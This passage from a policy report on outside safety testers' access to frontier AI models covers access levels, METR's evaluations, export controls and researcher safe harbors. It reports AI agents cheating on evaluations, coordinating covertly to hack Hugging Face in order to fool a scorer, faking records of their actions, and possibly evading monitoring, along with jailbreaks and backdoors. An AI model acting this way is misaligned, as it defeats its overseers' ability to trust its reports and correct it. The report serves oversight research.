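The study also describes one award, a 25-seat workspace granted to Lavinda. The university told its staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda did so, proposed supervised work with public or unrestricted data, and asked what approval it needed. The system created a ticket, but Lavinda had no substantive answer 18 days later, and still had none when the paper was published. The developer had already granted access, so this delay came from the university. Eighteen days is about 5% of the one-year term that four of the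 ten programs normally set.

The evidence has clear limits. AI models coded the ten programs in two separate passes, which agreed on duration for all ten but on the path from award to use for only five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.275 for the path from award to use, 0.355 for responsibility and 0.492 for measures of success. Even perfect agreement would not prove the coding right, because both passes could make the same mistake. The university delay is a single case, described by Lavinda, who took part in it. It shows that such a delay can happen, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

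The university could have answered Lavinda's ticket, but a law forcing developers to open their models would not have helped. The fix may take little work; the University of Maryland, for example, publishes separate instructions for individual, purchased and centrally managed Claude accounts.

### What prompts alone can't show

Black-box access works well for proving that a model can do something. For example, one transcript of a model giving a tester usable instructions for an attack proves that it can. It is much harder to show that a model will not do something.

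If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that a tester sees no failure in *n* randomly chosen prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail 30,000 times a day. This bound holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones. That assumption fails for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because random prompts will almost never contain the trigger.

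*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that black-box results depend heavily on how skilfully the tester prompts the model, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

Somewhat deeper access makes it much easier to measure how likely a rare output is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the chance of a particular harmful answer is one in a million, a black-box tester needs about a million attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can calculate that chance in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This works only for an exact wording, and the model could express the same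 harmful idea in many other ways.

A model that deliberately does badly on a test can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability. Further training on new examples, called fine-tuning, may reveal the hidden ability. Researchers with white-box access can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

### Access levels, with a worked example

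In January 2026 there was no common way to describe how much access a tester had received, so Charnock and colleagues proposed one. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine these into three access levels. The middle level, "grey-box" access, includes access to some of the model's internals.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box, including versions without safety training, written reasoning, and the option to turn filters off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls, the filters' responses | White-box: activations, gradients (the signals used in training), custom training objectives |
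| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | Full internal reports and transcripts, details of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 requires | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or cases where release depends on the result |

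Consider a tester who wants to know whether a new model can break into computers. The tester has 200 tasks, each with a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. (The scores below are invented.)

At AL1, the tester starts with the ordinary version of the model, which solves 10 tasks and refuses most of the others. The tester then tries a version without safety training, with the filters off, and it solves 60, which shows that refusals had been hiding much of the model's ability. The model's written reasoning helps the tester see which of the remaining 140 failures came from a lack of ability and which came from a misunderstood instruction. The score is now 30%, with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. The tester still can't give a firm upper limit, because that error margin doesn't account for whether better prompting would have raised the score.

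At AL2, the tester fine-tunes the model on solved examples of similar tasks, and the model now solves 110 tasks. The AL1 result had badly understated what an attacker who could retrain the model could get from it. The tester can also see how the filters respond to each disguised request, which makes the filters' weak points easier to find. The developer's description of its own tests might explain why it reported a lower score, perhaps because it gave the model fewer attempts. The tester would still need AL3 to look at activations and check whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

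The scheme is weakest on time, because AL2 gives testers much more to do but requires no more days than AL1. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers need time to use extra access and information. Many testers don't get the AL1 minimum, which comes from the EU Code of Practice. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a tester who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers can use many grey-box and white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They think AL2 is clearly feasible, which is persuasive because developers have already offered most of its parts to someone. AL3 is less certain, because they found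 no public record of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

### Testing by invitation

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version and a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning), and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The model access was close to AL1. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication.

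METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

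The access was enough to catch the model cheating, but METR could not answer a question it considered more important for the future. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine which, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Developers have since opened some of those systems. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR published in October 2026. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed (METR, 2026).

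METR lists six evaluations, reviews and stress tests for Anthropic and two for OpenAI between January and early November 2026. This is a real achievement without a law requiring it, but it depends on trust between the companies and a small group of people. A good researcher unknown to both companies has little chance of a similar invitation. Outside testers can also be a security risk. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

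### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list what OpenAI gave them:

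- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an unauthorized message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, with raw chains of thought
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, to help analyze the data

The outside researchers could not run the unreleased model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The outside researchers could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not search it themselves. OpenAI limited the period under review to June 26 through July 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

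The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments.

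This access doesn't fit neatly into the AL scheme. The investigators had no access to the main model, but they saw the kind of internal transcripts that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. For investigating a past incident, the records may be more useful than the model.

The selection of records also mattered. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received nearly 1,200 from a broader search, including some they already had. Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding of the events had "shifted greatly" during that last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days, the public account would probably have been materially different.

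Jackson and Ford object that the company responsible for the incident chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The investigators' own report partly supports this objection. In it, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits and supplying more data when asked, which no law required.

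More access would not have solved every problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The agents were often unreliable, and Sol was one of the models involved in the breach.

METR had called for a higher standard in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the restrictions on the investigators, TechSpot reported.

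### Open-weight models as a substitute

During the breach at Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyze the attack, but usage restrictions blocked their forensic work, so they ran an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI later gave the company access to its models without the restrictive safety filters, according to The Record.

Researchers who download a model can do everything AL3 allows on the model side. They can read its activations, retrain it, and remove its safeguards to see what remains. The developer can't withdraw or update their copy, so other researchers can repeat the experiment years later. Much of the evidence that white-box methods find harmful behavior that prompting misses comes from downloadable models.

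The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, which is close enough for a lot of safety research. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, a definition that would include the best open-weight models. The gap matters more for research on the newest and least understood abilities. Running a very large model also takes expensive chips, which public computing allocations help provide.

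A bigger difficulty is that each developer trains its models differently. A researcher who finds a deceptive tendency in a Chinese open-weight model learns something about how such tendencies can arise, but cannot conclude that Claude or GPT has the same one. Information about the training data would not be enough to check. Charnock and colleagues note that backdoors are very hard to detect through prompts, even for a tester who has the full dataset.

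### Should developers release small "analog" models?

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law to narrow this difference. It would require every company that releases a frontier model to publish the weights of a much smaller "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the larger model. The developer would train it on the same data, then train it to imitate the larger model, a process called distillation. Researchers could study the analog freely, and the developer could apply their findings to the original.

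Researchers' use of Meta's Llama models gives some idea of the likely demand for access. Upadhyay and colleagues count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama derivatives to work on jailbreak defenses, interpretability and similar problems.

The proposal depends on findings carrying over from small models to large ones. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor that made small models misbehave almost every time the trigger appeared. They then took a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes behavior when added to a model's activations, from a model with half a billion parameters and applied it to one with three billion, which cut the rate of misbehavior to below 5%. Another team transferred steering vectors from models with one or three billion parameters to one with eight billion.

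These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was about eightfold, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. The second team found that models represent individual tokens similarly from one billion to 70 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't test whether a safety fix still works. The transfer method in the first experiment also required access to the internals of both models, so an outsider with only the analog would need the developer to carry out the last step. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviors may appear only at frontier scale and that the research is at an early stage.

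The proposal's cost estimate looks too low. The estimate for an analog with eight billion parameters is $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Most of this pays for 5,700 hours of chip time. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at a typical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is enough time to train on fewer than 200 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Training the analog on the same data as a frontier model, as the proposal requires, could therefore cost around $6 million, which a company that trains frontier models could still easily afford.

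Developers would also object that an analog might reveal something about their training data, and that criminals could practice jailbreaks on it before attacking the original. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release and make the first year voluntary. Limiting the analog's size reduces the danger, but also reduces what researchers can learn. An analog of the model behind the Hugging Face breach might help explain why that model was so persistent, but the analog would probably be too weak to take part in a hack that hundreds of agents coordinated over several days.

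## How do officials control safety testers' access without an AI law?

Government testers still depended on developers' consent in 2026. But even without an AI law, the US government influenced who could test several leading models. It used an export-control order in June and, according to press reports, a private request in September.

### How the voluntary agreements work

CAISI made its first testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had renegotiated both by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month it signed agreements with three more developers. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements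 allow testing in classified environments.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government usually won't discuss which ones. When asked in a parliamentary question in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public therefore often can't tell whether a developer has refused AISI early access.

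A willing developer can make the testing much more productive. Anthropic let government testers see the scores from its classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests) so the testers could adjust their attacks as they went. It also kept in daily contact with them during critical phases, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

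In May 2024, a committee of British MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit the previous November. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to identify any companies that had refused access.

### What the June executive order added

The voluntary framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2 covers models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests. According to Lawfare, the framework allows the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

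The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. A foreign institute or nonprofit tester that counted as a partner would therefore have to wait for the US government to finish. The government also helps choose the partners. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure as the purposes of this choice. It doesn't mention independent safety research as a reason for early access, and it creates no rights that a developer or tester could enforce in court.

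### The export-control directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every user.

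The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The letter cited a rule meant to keep American technology from foreign military-intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the public record of the models' hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

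Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had revealed nothing unique to Fable, because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, blocking Fable did little to stop foreign attackers from doing what the Amazon report described. The government could still have feared that someone would soon find a more serious bypass.

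The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic later proposed scoring four things: how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon method would score very low on added capability. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that, according to one person familiar with the dispute, a shared standard might have prevented the export controls.

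On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later it dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for foreigners in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

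By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government computing power, staff to help with the tests, and earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. American government testers may well have better access now than before the dispute.

### Did researchers lose access in June?

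Anthropic's total shutdown cut off Fable 5 for almost three weeks, both for foreign researchers at American institutions and for their American colleagues. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition of a foreign national left out permanent residents, so it covered a doctoral student on a visa but not a green-card holder. Researchers in both groups could still use Anthropic's other models. Most researchers never had access to Mythos 5 in the first place.

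There is no clear evidence that the directive stopped any particular research project, and neither Anthropic's announcements nor the legal analyses by Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review name one. Fable had been public for only three days, so few outside studies could have depended on it. The directive may have done more harm inside Anthropic, where for two weeks foreign employees needed a license to work with the company's newest models. That could have interrupted safety work on those models, but Anthropic's announcements do not describe any interruption.

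AISI's British staff were also foreign nationals under the directive. They had examined both models before release, as a minister told the House of Lords on June 16 (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic still lost its product three days after launch. Another developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating with testers gives little protection, although Anthropic responded by offering more cooperation.

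### OpenAI's delay and the unpublished framework

The government took a softer approach to OpenAI. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In July, press reports described a government "green light" for the wider release, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved it.

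In early August the administration reportedly finalized the framework called for in the June order, but did not publish it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) cited an Axios report that the process would apply only to closed models. If that is right, it should have little effect on researchers who study open-weight models. CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted-access programs. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

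### How AISI lost access and recovered it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. The letter did not establish why. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organizations.

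AISI still had access to at least one developer, OpenAI. A British government spokesperson and de Zoete confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's public release.

On September 24 Politico reported a much broader restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The White House did not respond to reporters, and neither company would comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard). British ministers never confirmed on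 the record that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

The official's reason makes some sense. If a new model can find unknown flaws in government computers, the government will want to fix them before more people have the model. But if American testers use the full 30 days and the developer then releases the model immediately, AISI gets no time to test it before the public has access.

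On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On October 12 Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

That announcement is solid evidence that AISI had access to at least one new model. It is weaker evidence that the September restriction had ended, because Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list all the models under evaluation, so it was unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 yet. The Indian Express reported that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest generation. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology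 had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement would be.

### Is this licensing without a law?

Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States had started to license frontier models. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The progressive Center for American Progress made a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. After June 12, companies knew what the government could do if they refused a White House request. Such requests therefore worked much like requirements, even though the June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

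This argument is strongest for Anthropic, because the June 12 letter required a license. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the negotiations "a very productive process", and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. But when he announced the limited launch, Altman called it "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, which suggests that the company did not freely choose the limit.

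Critics mainly object to the procedure. The Cato Institute objected that the government had justified the June controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Nobody outside the process knows what would make the government restrict a model, or what a developer must do to get the restriction lifted. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell them apart.

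The legal basis for the June letter was also doubtful. Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Harvard Law Review adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could respond that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

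So the June directive could at least be challenged in court. An informal request is much harder to challenge, because there is no order for a judge to cancel. AISI would have had even weaker grounds for a challenge in September, since the request had gone to the developers and AISI had no legal right to their models.

The disagreement is mostly about who should have to give reasons, and to whom, rather than whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

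### Would a legal right of access have helped AISI?

A British law giving testers a right of access would have been most useful in 2024, when developers themselves were the obstacle to access. According to press reports, the obstacle in 2026 was the US government, which British law can do much less about. The table compares what a British right of access and an American law could each do.

| Obstacle | A British right of access | An American law |
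| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer refuses to share a model | Would help if Britain could penalize the company | Would help AISI only if it covered foreign testers |
| The White House asks a developer to wait | Would give the developer a legal reason to decline | Could require a written order that courts can review |
| A US export control forbids sharing | Would leave the developer facing two conflicting laws | Could exempt allied governments' testers |

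If American and British law conflicted, an American developer would probably follow American law. Its headquarters, most of its staff and usually its model weights are in the United States, where breaking export controls can be a crime. Britain could threaten to fine the company or restrict its British business, but restrictions would also deprive British customers of useful products. That threat would have been especially weak for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

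The inspection clause that the British government proposed in October could still help developers resist informal requests from the White House. A developer that wanted to keep working with AISI could say that British law required it to share the model, and the White House would then have to drop the request or issue a formal order.

An American statute could do more for AISI or make things worse. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the NSA up to 60 days to review a model before release. If the bill also made foreign testers wait for the result, it would make the arrangement reported in September permanent. A better law for AISI would let trusted foreign institutes test at the same time as CAISI.

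Diplomacy worked quickly in this case. The Telegraph reported the reversal 17 days after Politico reported the request. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to NDTV Profit. A court case over a statutory right could easily have taken longer. But AISI would have to rely on diplomacy again next time, and Parliament might again first hear about the problem from a newspaper. A modest British law could at least require AISI to tell Parliament whenever it fails to get a model it has asked to test.

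## What can researchers test and publish without being sued, banned or fired?

A developer can sue an outside researcher or ban their account, redact a contracted evaluator's report, and fire an employee who tells outsiders too much. American and British law does little to stop any of this.

### How can a safety test break the rules?

To test whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it for hate speech. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many such tests. A user who breaks the terms can lose their account, often without explanation or appeal, and the company can also sue.

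Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, repeatedly lost access after publishing evidence that the generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Companies can block a suspended user's credit card and email address from being used for a new account, and the lost subscription fees soon reach hundreds of dollars.

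The evidence on how researchers react is thinner. The paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who described choosing milder attacks to study and sharing sensitive results only with close contacts. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone who had already given up on such research, so the sample can't show how many studies were never done.

Researchers are less likely to be sued than banned. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law by ruling that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not when they merely use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This makes it hard to sue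 a paying customer under the CFAA just for typing prohibited prompts. The risk is much greater for a tester who reaches other users' data, or who opens a new account after a ban, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

The CFAA also carries criminal penalties. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing. The policy defines such research as work on security flaws, so a study of whether a model is biased or deceives its users might not qualify.

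Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could argue that its filters are such measures and that a jailbreak bypasses them. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office thought an exemption wouldn't help the researchers much because their difficulties came from the platforms' control over accounts, not from Section 1201. The Office is probably right about the main obstacle, but the refusal left the smaller legal risk in place. Exemptions come up for review every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

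### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to good-faith researchers. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the developer would promise not to sue, to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, to make no claim under Section 1201, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the test. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or touching their data. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a judgment that Anthropic and Meta had reserved entirely for themselves.

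A developer that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so the second promise is a technical safe harbor against suspensions. In one version, universities or nonprofits would decide who counts as a researcher, and each institution would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. In the other, the developer would decide, but it would run an appeals process with published criteria and reinstate researchers it had banned by mistake.

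One objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so someone who keeps a flaw secret and exploits it isn't protected. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor because lawsuits come after the event anyway. It is weaker for the technical safe harbor, since a ban is supposed to stop harm while it is happening, and reviewing the case later can't undo the release of instructions for a weapon. Vetting by universities would handle this better, but it could exclude people like Southen who have no institutional affiliation.

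Companies also can't promise immunity from prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in certain places, even to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues think reliable protection from criminal charges may require a statute.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. Other developers' safe harbors at the time covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts, but not jailbreaks. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending targeted safe harbors for research and auditing, which suggests that voluntary adoption had not solved the problem. They wanted protection to depend on following established good practice and to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for damage a careless tester caused.

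### What can contracted evaluators publish?

Evaluators who contract with a developer have permission to test but usually give the developer some control over the report. The amount of control varies a lot, even for the same evaluator. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* one week before publication, for notice rather than approval. It still made minor edits in response to their comments, and had already removed some supporting details without flagging each removal in the text.

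METR accepted stricter terms when it and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The two groups could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell how much was missing or whether it mattered.

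In November OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Two of them published detailed terms. Under the terms in OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask for removals just because a finding makes it look bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, because readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusions that rely on it.

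The rule on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation, but not what the engineer said.

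Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and may request redactions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It can take a disputed redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee is more independent than the executives, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. The published terms mention no outside arbitrator.

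Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap because an unreleased model was behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar tendencies in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak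 to more people and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over so much of the investigation's scope.

Evaluators also face pressure that doesn't come from contracts. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its report, that it was selective about which redactions it fought, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim. It also let companies choose a "silent exit option". METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the same pressure probably affects evaluators who don't write about it.

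### What can employees say?

Employees can learn things about unreleased models that no outside evaluator will see, and they need their employer's approval to publish them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can). He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one former employee's account, and it is hard to check because blocked papers generally leave no public record.

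Confidentiality agreements still bind employees after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped this demand after the press reported it.

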